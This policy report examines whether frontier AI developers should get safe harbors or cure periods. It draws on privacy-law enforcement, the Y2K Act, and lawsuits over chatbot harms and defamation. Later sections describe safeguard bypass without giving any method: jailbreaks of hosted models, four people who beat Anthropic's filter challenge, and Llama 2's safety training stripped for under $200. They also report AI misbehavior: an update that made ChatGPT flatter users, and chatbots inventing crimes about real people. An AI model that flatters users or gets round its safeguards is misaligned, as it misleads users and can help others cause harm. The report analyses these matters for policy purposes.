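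The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) suggests that Congress could check whether providers stop meeting the safe harbor's conditions, and could make some of those conditions mandatory. Van der Sar's *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability* reports that two bills introduced in 2026 would use court orders to make internet providers block foreign pirate sites, and that one of them also offers providers broad protection from liability. That protection is worth less to providers after *Cox* than it would have been a year earlier.

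### What AI developers could owe

The Congressional Research Service expects Cox to also make it harder for copyright owners to hold AI companies liable for what their users do. The ruling doesn't protect a developer from claims over its own copying. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

For other harms, developers would benefit most if section 230 covered what their models write. The courts haven't settled whether it does, but the wording is unfavorable to developers. The section protects against liability only for information that someone else provided, and it treats anyone who helped create or develop information, even in part, as a provider of it. That probably includes the developer of a model that composes an answer, although a developer could argue that the model merely rearranges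 other people's text, or that the user's prompt determined the result. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote section 230, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI, but their opinion doesn't bind a court.

Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, didn't rely on section 230 when it first asked a court to dismiss the best-known injury case. Megan Garcia had sued the company and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the app's characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The companies agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026, so no appeals court would review the judge's reasoning.

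Families have brought similar claims against OpenAI. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits followed on a single day in November, four of them over suicides. In December the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. Her case is closer to the accidents that worry legislators, because she was a bystander and had never agreed to the product's terms.

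States have also sued. Utah included Snapchat's AI chatbot in a consumer protection suit against the app's owner in June 2025, and Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Consumer protection laws typically allow a penalty for each violation, so a product with millions of users can cost its developer far more than the $1 million maximum for a first violation of the state frontier laws, as Meta's $17 billion settlement over its social networks suggests.

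Victims of a large-scale misuse of AI would have a harder case. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients would have to prove that the developer had been careless and that its carelessness had helped cause their injuries. Courts sometimes hold a company responsible for a crime it should have foreseen, but they often treat someone else's deliberate crime as the sole legal cause of the harm.

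Europe is moving toward stricter liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property or the loss of personal data must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence.

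The directive also makes this easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The developer of a model that another company builds into its product can be liable too. A missing safety update can count as a defect.

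In most cases, developers can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Businesses can't claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would exclude much of the damage from a cyberattack.

### How much would protection be worth?

Protection from the small penalties in the state frontier laws is worth very little to a large developer. The developer might accept the safe harbor to avoid filing the same report twice, but it wouldn't delay a model to qualify.

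Protection from damages could be worth far more, though less than the size of the lawsuits suggests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a $10 billion accident, and that the victims would have a 50 percent chance of proving negligence. The developer's expected damages are 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $100 million. A testing program would help it in court, reducing the victims' chance of winning to 10 percent and the expected damages to $20 million.

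Testing therefore saves the developer $80 million even without a safe harbor. If the program costs $60 million, the developer will run it anyway. A safe harbor for developers that run the program would save the developer the remaining $20 million, at the victims' expense, without changing its behavior. The safe harbor changes the decision only if the program costs between $80 million and $100 million. If the tests also prevent accidents, that range is narrower.

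Under strict liability, the same safe harbor would have a much larger effect. The developer would expect to pay 0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million whether or not it had tested, unless the tests prevented accidents, so it would accept any condition that cost less than $200 million in return for full protection. But developers face their strictest liability in Europe, and an American state can't excuse them from it. A state can only protect them from claims under its own law, where a careful developer already has a good chance of winning.

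Developers may still want that protection more than these averages imply, because the law is unsettled and a single verdict could be enormous. The value that comes from this uncertainty could disappear, as it did for internet providers. If appeals courts decided that section 230 covers chatbots, or that a model's answers aren't a product, developers could stop meeting a safe harbor's conditions and lose little. A legislature can reduce this risk by writing the liability into the same statute as the safe harbor, or by requiring the most important precautions, as Congress did with the 48-hour rule.

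## Do cure and grace periods produce compliance or delay?

State privacy laws offer the best evidence on cure periods. About 20 states have passed such laws since 2018, many with a cure provision, and in several states that provision has expired. Some regulators have published their results, and researchers have checked thousands of websites from the outside.

### California's 30-day right to cure

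The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents see the data a company holds about them, have it deleted, and opt out of its sale. It took effect on 1 January 2020, and the state attorney general began enforcing it six months later. Until 2023, a company violated the act only if it failed to fix a problem within 30 days of notice, as the law firm ZwillGen explains in *First Year of CCPA Enforcement is Dominated by the “Cure” Period* (2021).

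In July 2021, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that 75 percent of the companies his office had notified had fixed the problem in time. The other 25 percent were still within their 30-day cure period or under investigation, according to Duball's *California attorney general offers CCPA enforcement update, launches reporting tool*. The office had not publicly fined anyone. The most common problem was a privacy policy that failed to tell customers about their rights.

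The 75 percent figure covers only companies that received a notice, and Bonta said only that his office had sent "quite a few." In the office's view, all of these companies were violating the law when they were notified. The figure therefore measures how companies respond to a notice, not how careful they were beforehand or how companies that never received one behave.

A test of a single requirement shows how large that second group could be. Global Privacy Control is a browser setting that tells every website not to sell or share the visitor's data. In July 2021 Bonta's office published guidance that companies must honor it. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (Charatan and Birrell, 2023) checked 25,000 popular websites in November 2022, when the cure right still applied. Of the 2,429 sites that had a link for opting out of data sales, only 8.7 percent also honored the signal. The study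 relied on a code in which sites record a visitor's choice, so it missed any site that honored the signal without using the code, but 8.7 percent is still far below 75 percent.

Bonta announced the first public enforcement action, against the cosmetics retailer Sephora, in August 2022, more than two years after enforcement began. He alleged that Sephora had not disclosed that it sold personal information, had ignored Global Privacy Control signals, and lacked valid contracts with the companies that collected data through its website and app (Andres 2025, *Lessons Learned 3 Years After First CCPA Enforcement Action*). Sephora had received a notice but did not cure the alleged violations within the 30 days allowed. It agreed to pay $1.2 million.

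### Did websites change when the rules did?

The first six months of California's privacy law, before enforcement began, amounted to a grace period. For *(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous* (2020), O'Connor, Siebel and colleagues checked the 500 most popular US websites just as that period ended. Of the 207 sites that admitted selling data, 97 percent offered some way to opt out, but only 84 percent had the required link on their homepage. Another 163 sites neither offered an opt-out nor denied selling data, so some of them may have been breaking the law.

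Six months later, only 55 sites were in that doubtful group. Most of the improvement came from sites that now said they didn't sell data. The number saying this rose from 116 to 207, while the share of sellers with a homepage link rose only from 83.6 to 85.6 percent. Many of the new statements were probably true, but adding a sentence to a privacy policy is one of the easiest fixes a site can make.

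An amended law took effect on 1 January 2023, and regulators no longer had to offer companies time to cure. Charatan and Birrell repeated their check every month for a year. The number of sites that honored the opt-out signal rose from 235 in November 2022 to 715 in January 2023, then more slowly to 814 by November 2023.

We would expect that jump if companies had been relying on the cure right, but the amended law also gave them a new reason to honor the signal, because sites that did so no longer needed an opt-out link. Sites that honored the signal and had no link increased from 23 to 197, which accounts for 174 of the 480 additional sites. The exemption can't explain the other 306, which had a link anyway. Sephora's settlement a few months earlier or the publicity around the new law might explain those.

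Regulators began to enforce the amended law in July 2023. The researchers saw no jump in compliance with the signal that month, though more privacy policies started to mention it. This is a weak test of whether enforcement increases compliance, because the attorney general could already enforce the signal under the old law, and a court had just postponed enforcement of the new regulations until March 2024.

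Compliance also changed little around that later date. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined sites that appeared to sell or share data and used at least one of four codes for recording opt-outs. Of these sites, 44 percent fully honored the signal in December 2023, 43 percent in February 2024 and 45 percent in April.

Other studies also found partial compliance after the automatic cure right ended. In *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*, Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) identified 496 sites that the law probably covered. By the end of July 2023, 70 percent of them had an opt-out link. Fewer than 30 percent of the sites without a link claimed that they didn't sell data. *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* (2024) reports that companies fully resolved 74 percent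 of opt-out requests, compared with 40 percent in a 2021 Consumer Reports study, but the two studies had different aims.

The most recent audit, from 2026, is much less encouraging. The privacy firm webXray visited more than 7,000 popular sites from a California internet address with the signal turned on. Google still tracked the visitor in 86 percent of cases, Meta in 69 percent and Microsoft in 50 percent, according to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026). Google said the audit was based on a misunderstanding of its products, and Microsoft said some of its cookies are necessary for operations. A cookie alone doesn't prove that a company sold or shared anyone's data, so these percentages may overstate the violations. They still give little reason to think that ending a cure right is enough to make companies comply.

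### Connecticut's letters

Connecticut's privacy law took effect on 1 July 2023. Until the end of 2024, the attorney general had to give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a cure was possible. The office sent more than a dozen notices in the first six months, ten of them about privacy policies, according to the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024).

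Several companies made changes quickly. Some improved parts of their policies that the office hadn't criticized, and at least one made changes even though it believed it was too small for the law to apply. A cure notice is cheaper than a lawsuit, but someone still has to check the fixes. Every case needed follow-up, some companies' fixes left part of the problem in place, and the office couldn't say with certainty how many companies had fully cured their violations.

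By the end of 2024, the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General had sent more than two dozen notices in three sweeps of privacy policies, and nearly all the recipients had taken steps to comply. According to the office's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025), companies added opt-out links, deleted language that implied a charge for exercising privacy rights, and removed contradictory statements about whether they sold data. Besides revising its privacy policy, one telehealth company assessed the risks of its use of health data and changed how it obtained patients' consent.

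The letters didn't seem to improve compliance among companies that hadn't received one. More than a year after the law took effect, the office was still finding privacy policies with "glaring facial deficiencies," including some that nobody had updated for years.

Since January 2025 the office has been able to decide whether to offer a cure period. It still writes to companies first in many cases, but they are no longer guaranteed 60 days to cure. In August 2025, for example, it joined California and Colorado in sending letters to businesses that appeared to ignore opt-out signals, asking them to comply immediately.

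The office also reached its first settlement under the law in 2025, with the ticket marketplace TicketNetwork. In November 2023 it had told the company that its privacy policy was hard to read, left out important rights and contained request tools that didn't work. TicketNetwork fixed these problems in December 2024, about 11 months after the 60-day cure period ended. Mintz's *No More Warnings* (2025) describes repeated warnings between the first notice and the fixes. The company paid $85,000 and agreed to review its policy every year, according to the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025*.

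The TicketNetwork case is consistent with the idea that a cure right reserves enforcement for companies that resist complying. It also shows how long such a company can wait before the state makes it pay.

Cure notices were less useful for protecting children. New duties to minors took effect in October 2024, and the office issued only two violation notices under them in the first year. It relied more on requests for information, because many of the problems were complex, weren't apparent from reading a policy and were not easily "fixed." It is much harder to settle in 60 days whether an app's design keeps teenagers online too long than whether a link works.

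### Oregon and Texas

Oregon's law took effect on 1 July 2024 with a 30-day cure period. In the first six months, the state opened and closed 21 cases involving cure letters, and most companies quickly updated their policies or request tools, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* of March 2025. The state also sent some businesses, including 20 data brokers (companies that trade in personal data), "light" letters asking them to mention the new law in their privacy policies.

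By the end of the first year, Oregon residents had filed 214 complaints, and the state had closed 38 cases. Companies were slower to comply with people's right to ask for a list of the specific businesses that received their data, which no other general state privacy law had offered before. Many of the companies that drew complaints still failed to provide the list properly, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* of August 2025. To comply, a company must trace where its data went, which takes more than updating a privacy policy.

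Oregon's cure right expired on 1 January 2026. The Oregon Department of Justice had warned in its *Quarterly Enforcement Report* (2025) that it might start with formal demands for evidence instead of cure letters. It can now seek up to $7,500 per violation without offering a chance to cure. It also opens investigations on its own initiative, sometimes using automated scanning tools, according to Stoel Rives' *Oregon Privacy Compliance in 2026*.

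Texas made its 30-day cure right permanent. To use it, a company must tell the attorney general in writing that it has fixed the violation, provide documents that show how, and change its internal policies if needed to prevent a repeat. The company may then avoid a penalty for the first violation, but if it breaks these written commitments, the state can seek up to $7,500 per violation.

| State | Cure period | When the automatic right ended | What officials reported |
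|---|---|---|---|
| California | 30 days | 1 January 2023 | 75 percent of notified companies had cured by July 2021 |
| Connecticut | 60 days | 31 December 2024 | Nearly all recipients of privacy policy notices took steps to comply |
| Oregon | 30 days | 1 January 2026 | 38 cure-letter cases closed in the first year |
| Texas | 30 days | Permanent | No comparable figures |

The permanent right to cure hasn't stopped Texas from suing. In January 2025 it filed the first lawsuit under any of these general state privacy laws, accusing the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity of secretly collecting drivers' location data through phone apps. But the state's 2024 settlement with Meta over facial recognition, for $1.4 billion, was based on older laws, including a biometric privacy law that has no cure period and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A company deciding how much to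 spend on compliance would probably worry more about the biometric law.

### A cheap lesson or a free first violation?

Defenders of cure rights see them as an inexpensive way to teach companies new rules. Charlotte Lunday, a privacy lawyer whom Duball interviewed, said California's notices clarified how the attorney general interpreted ambiguous parts of the law. Another lawyer, Darren Abernethy, thought a reasonable cure period might sometimes do more for consumers than immediate enforcement. Many companies made changes within weeks, whereas a lawsuit could have taken years. The difference matters to a small office like Oregon's, which had two attorneys and two analysts working full-time on privacy in early 2025.

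Critics answer that a cure right means the first violation carries no penalty, so a company that is unlikely to receive a notice does better to wait for one. Lunday's comments also lend this some support, since she said it wasn't surprising that many companies had relied on the 30-day period, particularly where the law was ambiguous. Customers go without their rights whether a company waits to save money or because it can't tell what the law requires, though the second reason is easier to excuse.

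State records show that most companies that received a notice at least tried to fix the problem, which supports the defenders of cure periods. The records give much less support to the idea that cure rights teach companies in general to comply. Connecticut and Oregon kept finding the same basic defects in other companies' policies, and California's websites widely ignored the opt-out signal while the cure right lasted.

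An automatic right to cure that expires seems better than a permanent one. It gives companies time to learn a new law, and after it expires, regulators can still offer a cure to a company that made an honest mistake. But its expiry changes little for companies that don't expect anyone to notice their violations. Oregon's scanning tools could matter more than the expiry date for violations that are visible from outside the company.

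### The Y2K Act

The Y2K Act of 1999 created a cure period for a technical problem with a known date. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Businesses feared many lawsuits over the resulting failures. President Clinton signed the act on 20 July, less than six months before 2000 began.

Anyone who wanted to sue for damages over such a failure first had to send the company a written notice describing the defect and the harm. The company had 30 days to respond. If it offered to repair the problem, the plaintiff had to wait another 60 days before suing, for a total of up to 90 days. A repair didn't cancel the company's liability for losses that had already occurred. The act didn't apply to claims for personal injury or wrongful death.

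The act was more generous to small businesses that broke a federal rule because of a Y2K failure. Agencies had to waive the fine for a first violation, but only if the business had made a reasonable effort to prevent the failure, started repairs promptly and told the agency within five business days of discovering the violation. Agencies could still impose a fine if the violation had caused actual harm. These conditions gave a business a reason to prepare before anything went wrong.

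It's hard to tell whether the Y2K Act accomplished much. The expected wave of lawsuits never came, but most of the expected computer failures didn't happen either. American companies and agencies had already done most of their repairs by the time the act passed, and some countries that had spent far less on repairs also got through the new year without serious trouble.

Y2K was also an unusually good candidate for a cure clause. Everyone knew the cause and the deadline in advance, and a corrected program would not need the same repair again. Frontier developers release new models every few months, and each can have flaws nobody has seen before.

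### Grace periods for AI

The Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models during the EU's grace year, which ended in August 2026, but it offered them a voluntary code of practice as a way to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

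The Commission said it would treat signatories of the code as acting in good faith even if they didn't immediately fulfill every commitment. This gave developers a reason to join early and talk openly with regulators. But signing is weak evidence that the grace year made anyone safer, because a company could sign without changing much. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all published frameworks for managing severe risks before the code existed.

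The year also left a gap in enforcement, though a grace period in one law does less damage if another law covers the same harm. In January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualized images of real people, the Commission opened an investigation into X, the social network where users had been making and posting them. It acted under the Digital Services Act, which already allowed fines.

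The EU was more lenient with high-risk AI, because it postponed the duties themselves. These duties cover systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. An amendment moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to apply.

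The delay had a good reason, since the technical standards meant to explain how to comply weren't ready. But a company that had prepared on time paid for work that its slower competitors could now put off for 16 months. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, so companies also had months to slow down and see whether it would pass. If companies learn to expect another extension, they have less reason to prepare for the next deadline.

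The duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It also said it would investigate companies during that time only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights.

The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, so suspending it makes little difference to a large developer. The act also has something like a permanent cure period for safety duties. A developer that fails to manage the risks of its most powerful model faces a fine only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem. That will remain true when the suspension ends, although Korean regulators will then be able to fine a company immediately for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

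## Which failures of a frontier AI model could be fixed after notice?

Texas, Colorado and Utah have AI laws that can give a company time to fix a violation. None of the three is mainly about frontier risks, but they show how legislators have handled two questions that a frontier law would also raise: who decides whether a violation can be fixed, and whether a company that broke the law on purpose gets the same chance as one that made a mistake.

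### The Texas clause

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The attorney general's notice must identify the provisions the company allegedly violated. The company must fix the violation within 60 days and state in writing that it has done so, has supplied documents showing how, and has made any changes to its internal policies needed to prevent further violations.

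A company that doesn't do this faces one of several penalties, according to the text from the Texas Legislature:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable, or for breaking the written statement;
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a court considers uncurable;
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

The act doesn't define what makes a violation curable, so a company may not know which penalty applies until a court decides. The highest penalty for an uncurable violation is $200,000, which is only 0.04 percent of $500 million, the revenue above which the state frontier laws treat a developer as large.

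The 60-day wait has no exception for emergencies or for violations that nobody can fix. It seems to cover injunctions (court orders to stop doing something) as well as penalties, because the attorney general has to sue to get either. If a system were hurting people every day, Texas apparently couldn't use this act to stop it for two months, though it might be able to use another law.

The act covers very few frontier risks. Nearly all its prohibitions on private developers require intent. For example, a company may not build or deploy a system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. If a model helps someone make a weapon because its developer was careless about safeguards, the developer hasn't violated any of these rules. The act also has no provisions on protecting model weights, publishing safety tests or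 keeping control of a model. A developer isn't liable if someone else uses its system in a prohibited way, and the state can't collect a penalty for a system the developer hasn't deployed.

The cure right looks odd alongside the intent requirement, because it gives a company that meant to break the law 60 days to stop. Such a company has a much weaker claim to leniency than one that misunderstood a new rule.

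The defense for companies that discover their own violations is also generous. Its wording requires a company to find the violation, through means such as testing or feedback, but not to fix it. A court might hesitate to excuse a developer that found a serious violation and ignored it, but little in the text would stop the developer from claiming the defense.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* notes that the cure right has no expiry date. The firm also thinks it is unclear whether the attorney general can demand information without first receiving a complaint from the public. Outsiders rarely know enough about a developer's internal failures to complain about them.

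### Colorado and Utah

Colorado's 2024 AI act required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It had a defense like the one in Texas but with stricter conditions. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk reference material, explains that a company had to discover and cure the violation, for instance through red-team testing or feedback it had encouraged from users. The company also had to follow a recognized risk-management framework, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

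That defense was barely tested. xAI challenged the act in court, and in April 2026 Colorado agreed not to enforce it until after the court ruled on xAI's request to block it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The replacement will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

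The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no such defense, but it does have a 60-day cure period. The attorney general must offer it only if he or she considers a cure possible. The state can skip the cure period if it can show that the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. If a violation comes to light during a lawsuit, a court may reduce the penalty for a company that fixes it within 60 days of written notice.

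Colorado will also have more data on its cure period than most states have on theirs. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cure periods the office offered, how many companies failed to meet them, and how many violations it considered impossible to cure. The clause expires on 1 January 2030, so legislators will have only two reports, from 2028 and 2029, when they decide whether to renew it.

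However, frontier developers will seldom need the Colorado clause. The act covers automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. It exempts general chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for such decisions and their terms forbid that use. Developers' main duties are to give business customers documents and updates, and a failure to do so is relatively easy to fix afterward.

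Utah negotiates cure terms case by case. A company can apply for a "regulatory mitigation agreement," which may include a cure period or lower fines. The Utah Office of AI Policy can't grant an agreement without the agency that regulates the company's industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

 

The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since May 2026, requires an applicant for an agreement to show that it has the expertise and money to run its system responsibly and a plan to monitor the risks. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of a year each. The office audits the company during that time and can end the agreement at any point.

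An earlier Utah agreement shows how a cure period can include immediate protection for users. ElizaChat, a mental health app, got 30 days to correct any instance where it strayed into therapy reserved for licensed professionals. TechBuzz News (2024) reports that the company also had to connect affected users with licensed therapists and refer severe cases to trusted adults.

### Sorting failures by what a fix can undo

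A cure period works best when fixing a failure late leaves nobody worse off than complying on time would have. The table sorts five kinds of frontier model failure by how close they come to meeting this condition. The times it lists are rough estimates.

| Failure | What the developer can do | Likely time | What stays harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or false safety document | Publish or correct it | Days, or months if the tests never took place | Decisions people made without the right information |
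| False statement about a person | Block the statement and correct its source | Days for a filter | The person's reputation among those who saw it |
| Bypassed safeguard in a hosted model | Restrict access, add a filter, restore an older version or retrain | Hours for a restriction, weeks for retraining | Anyone hurt with what users already obtained |
| Stolen or openly released weights | Close the security hole or withdraw the download | Hours to weeks | Control over every existing copy |
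| Mass-casualty event | Suspend the model and investigate | Hours to suspend, months to investigate | The dead and injured |

### Missing and false safety documents

Developers have published overdue safety documents without much difficulty. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card about six weeks later. A 60-day cure period would have covered both delays, even if it had started on the day of release.

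Publishing a document late does more damage if reading it on time would have changed someone's decision. A hospital might have chosen a different model, or an outside researcher might have noticed that the developer had skipped an important test. A developer that never ran the test has to run it as well as write the document, while the public is already using the model.

When a document is false, intent matters. A developer that misreports a test score by accident can correct it in a day. But if a developer could erase the violation by publishing the truth once caught, it would have little to lose by lying about a dangerous result. Colorado's exception for knowing violations would address this if the state could prove what the developer knew.

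### Blocking false statements about people

Chatbots sometimes invent crimes and attribute them to real people. The law professor Eugene Volokh has proposed a procedure for this, which he calls notice-and-blocking. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* describes roughly how it would work:

1. The person tells the company that its program is making a specific false claim, such as that they pleaded guilty to a federal crime.
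2. The company makes a basic check, for example by searching for the newspaper article that the program quoted.
3. If the claim looks invented, the company adds it to a list of statements that the program shouldn't make.
4. A filter compares the model's answers with the list before users see them. The company doesn't have to retrain the model.

Volokh tentatively argues in *Large Libel Models* that ignoring the notice could satisfy the "actual malice" standard, which public figures have to meet in an American libel case. The company would then know that the statement was false, or would be recklessly disregarding that possibility.

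The main technical difficulty is that a model rarely gives the same answer twice. A filter that looks for one sentence will miss the same accusation in different words. A broader filter may block true statements about the person, or about someone else with the same name. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would break off a reply rather than write certain names. One was the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had earlier claimed, falsely, that he had gone to prison for bribery. The block kept ChatGPT from repeating the libel, but also from discussing anyone called Brian Hood.

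Rephrased prompts are less of a problem here than for safeguards against weapons. Volokh points out that most of the damage comes from people who ask about someone by name. Few users would work to get around the filter, and those who did would have reason to distrust the answer. Volokh therefore asks only for reasonable steps to block a claim. Where the facts are genuinely disputed, such as when a model accurately repeats a credible newspaper's accusation, Volokh is inclined not to require the company to investigate.

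The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, would require more from the person complaining. It proposes that developers be liable only if they receive a notice identifying the exact prompt and output and then fail to act within a reasonable time. These details would help a developer find the error, but many victims couldn't provide them. Unlike a public post on a social network, a chatbot's defamatory statement may appear in a private conversation that the victim never sees.

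A filter also doesn't help people who have already read the false claim. A developer that keeps records of conversations could send those users a correction, which would be a fuller cure than just blocking future answers. Catching the mistake before anyone sees it would be better still. Volokh's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, in The Volokh Conspiracy, compares careless AI output with a defective product design, an approach that wouldn't depend on notice.

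### What happened in the defamation suits

American courts haven't settled whether ignoring a notice makes an AI company liable. OpenAI's 2025 win in the *Walters* case didn't test Volokh's idea, because Walters hadn't asked for a correction before suing. By October 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to PPC Land.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says he gave Google repeated notice. According to his complaint, he first objected publicly in December 2023, after Google's chatbot linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department twice in the summer of 2025, then sued that October over 22 statements that Google's AI had allegedly made since the second letter.

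The list shows how hard it would be to filter out every such claim. The claim that Starbuck had taken part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol allegedly appeared four times in the AI's output, and a filter could have caught it after the first report. But the output also allegedly included accusations of stalking, lying about military service and shooting a man in the leg. A filter that stopped all of these would have to flag almost any accusation against Starbuck, including true ones.

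On 24 July, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At that stage, she had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and ask only whether he could conceivably win. She noted that the court hadn't seen the two letters and didn't know which false statements, if any, they identified. Their contents could matter a great deal later, since a general complaint that a chatbot makes false statements gives a company much less to block than a list of specific ones.

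Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately biased its AI against him, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Adams would not rule out this theory before the parties had exchanged evidence. Starbuck settled a similar suit against Meta in August 2025 and then began advising the company on AI bias.

James Keene's case against Google may be a better test of notice-and-blocking, because he says Google kept repeating nearly the same claim. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said he was serving a life sentence without parole. He says an overview repeated the claim in June 2026, after he had told Google it was wrong. He hasn't proved these allegations, but a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case continue in September 2026, and he filed an amended complaint the next month, according to Bot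 Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

More rulings should follow. Volokh's running list in Reason's *Large Libel Models* includes at least nine such suits in US courts. A federal judge sent one of them, filed by a business, back to a Minnesota state court.

In a temporary injunction against Google, a Munich court went further than the American ones and held that AI Overviews are the company's own content (Moody, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, 2026). The overviews had falsely connected two local publishers with scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. The publishers had sent Google a formal demand to stop, and Google didn't respond adequately. If the court's reasoning survives, a developer in Germany may not be able to argue that it is responsible only once someone complains. The ruling is preliminary, and Google is contesting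 it (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026).

### Bypassed safeguards in a hosted model

Many developers run their models on servers they control and give customers access over the internet. If a user finds a jailbreak (a way of wording a request that gets past the model's safeguards), the developer can change the model or its filters for everyone at once.

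In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update within days after it made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Developers can take the same steps in response to a jailbreak. Restoring an older version is often the fastest safe choice because the developer already knows how it behaves.

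It is harder to tell whether a developer has fixed a jailbreak. Blocking one wording is easy, but attackers can try another. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a system of filters designed to stop a model from helping with chemical weapons. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels. If a cure clause required only that the reported prompt stop working, a developer could comply while leaving the weakness in place. An outside tester who tries new variations would give a regulator better evidence of whether the weakness was fixed.

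A developer that fixes a jailbreak can't take back what users already obtained with it. If someone used the jailbreak to write a program that stole a hospital's records, the fix won't restore the patients' privacy.

### Stolen and openly released weights

A developer loses most of its options once someone else has the model weights. It can improve its security, which may protect the next model, but it can't filter requests to a copy on another person's computer or switch that copy off.

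In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them for anyone to download. Meta sent copyright takedown notices, but the weights kept circulating. Takedowns can make copies harder to find, which may stop casual users but probably not a determined criminal.

Built-in safeguards offer little protection once a model's weights are public. In 2023, Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, Meta's openly released model, for less than $200. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in an open model can publish a safer version, and honest users may switch to it, but the people it most needs to stop will keep the old one.

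A cure period could still suit some violations involving model weights. If an auditor finds that a developer stores weights on a poorly protected server, the developer can fix the problem completely, but only if nobody has stolen the weights yet.

### Mass-casualty events

After a mass-casualty event, a developer can at most prevent another one. It can suspend the model within hours, preserve its records for investigators and help other developers check for the same flaw. Finding out exactly what the model contributed could take months.

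None of this cures the violation in any ordinary sense. The victims can seek damages, but money compensates poorly for a death, and the developer may not have enough to pay. A clause that canceled the penalty because the developer had since improved its safeguards would reward it for improvements it would almost certainly have made anyway.

The timing of the notice matters as much as the type of failure. A jailbreak that reveals how to make a pathogen is curable if a hired tester finds it before release. It is no longer fully curable once a member of the public has saved the answer, and after an attack, a fix does almost nothing about the harm already done. A law that classed every "safeguard failure" as curable would treat these cases alike.

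### Should developers get time to fix their models?

Some cure time is defensible because the technology is new and there is no settled standard for how well a model should resist jailbreaks. A developer may honestly believe it has done enough until a regulator tells it otherwise.

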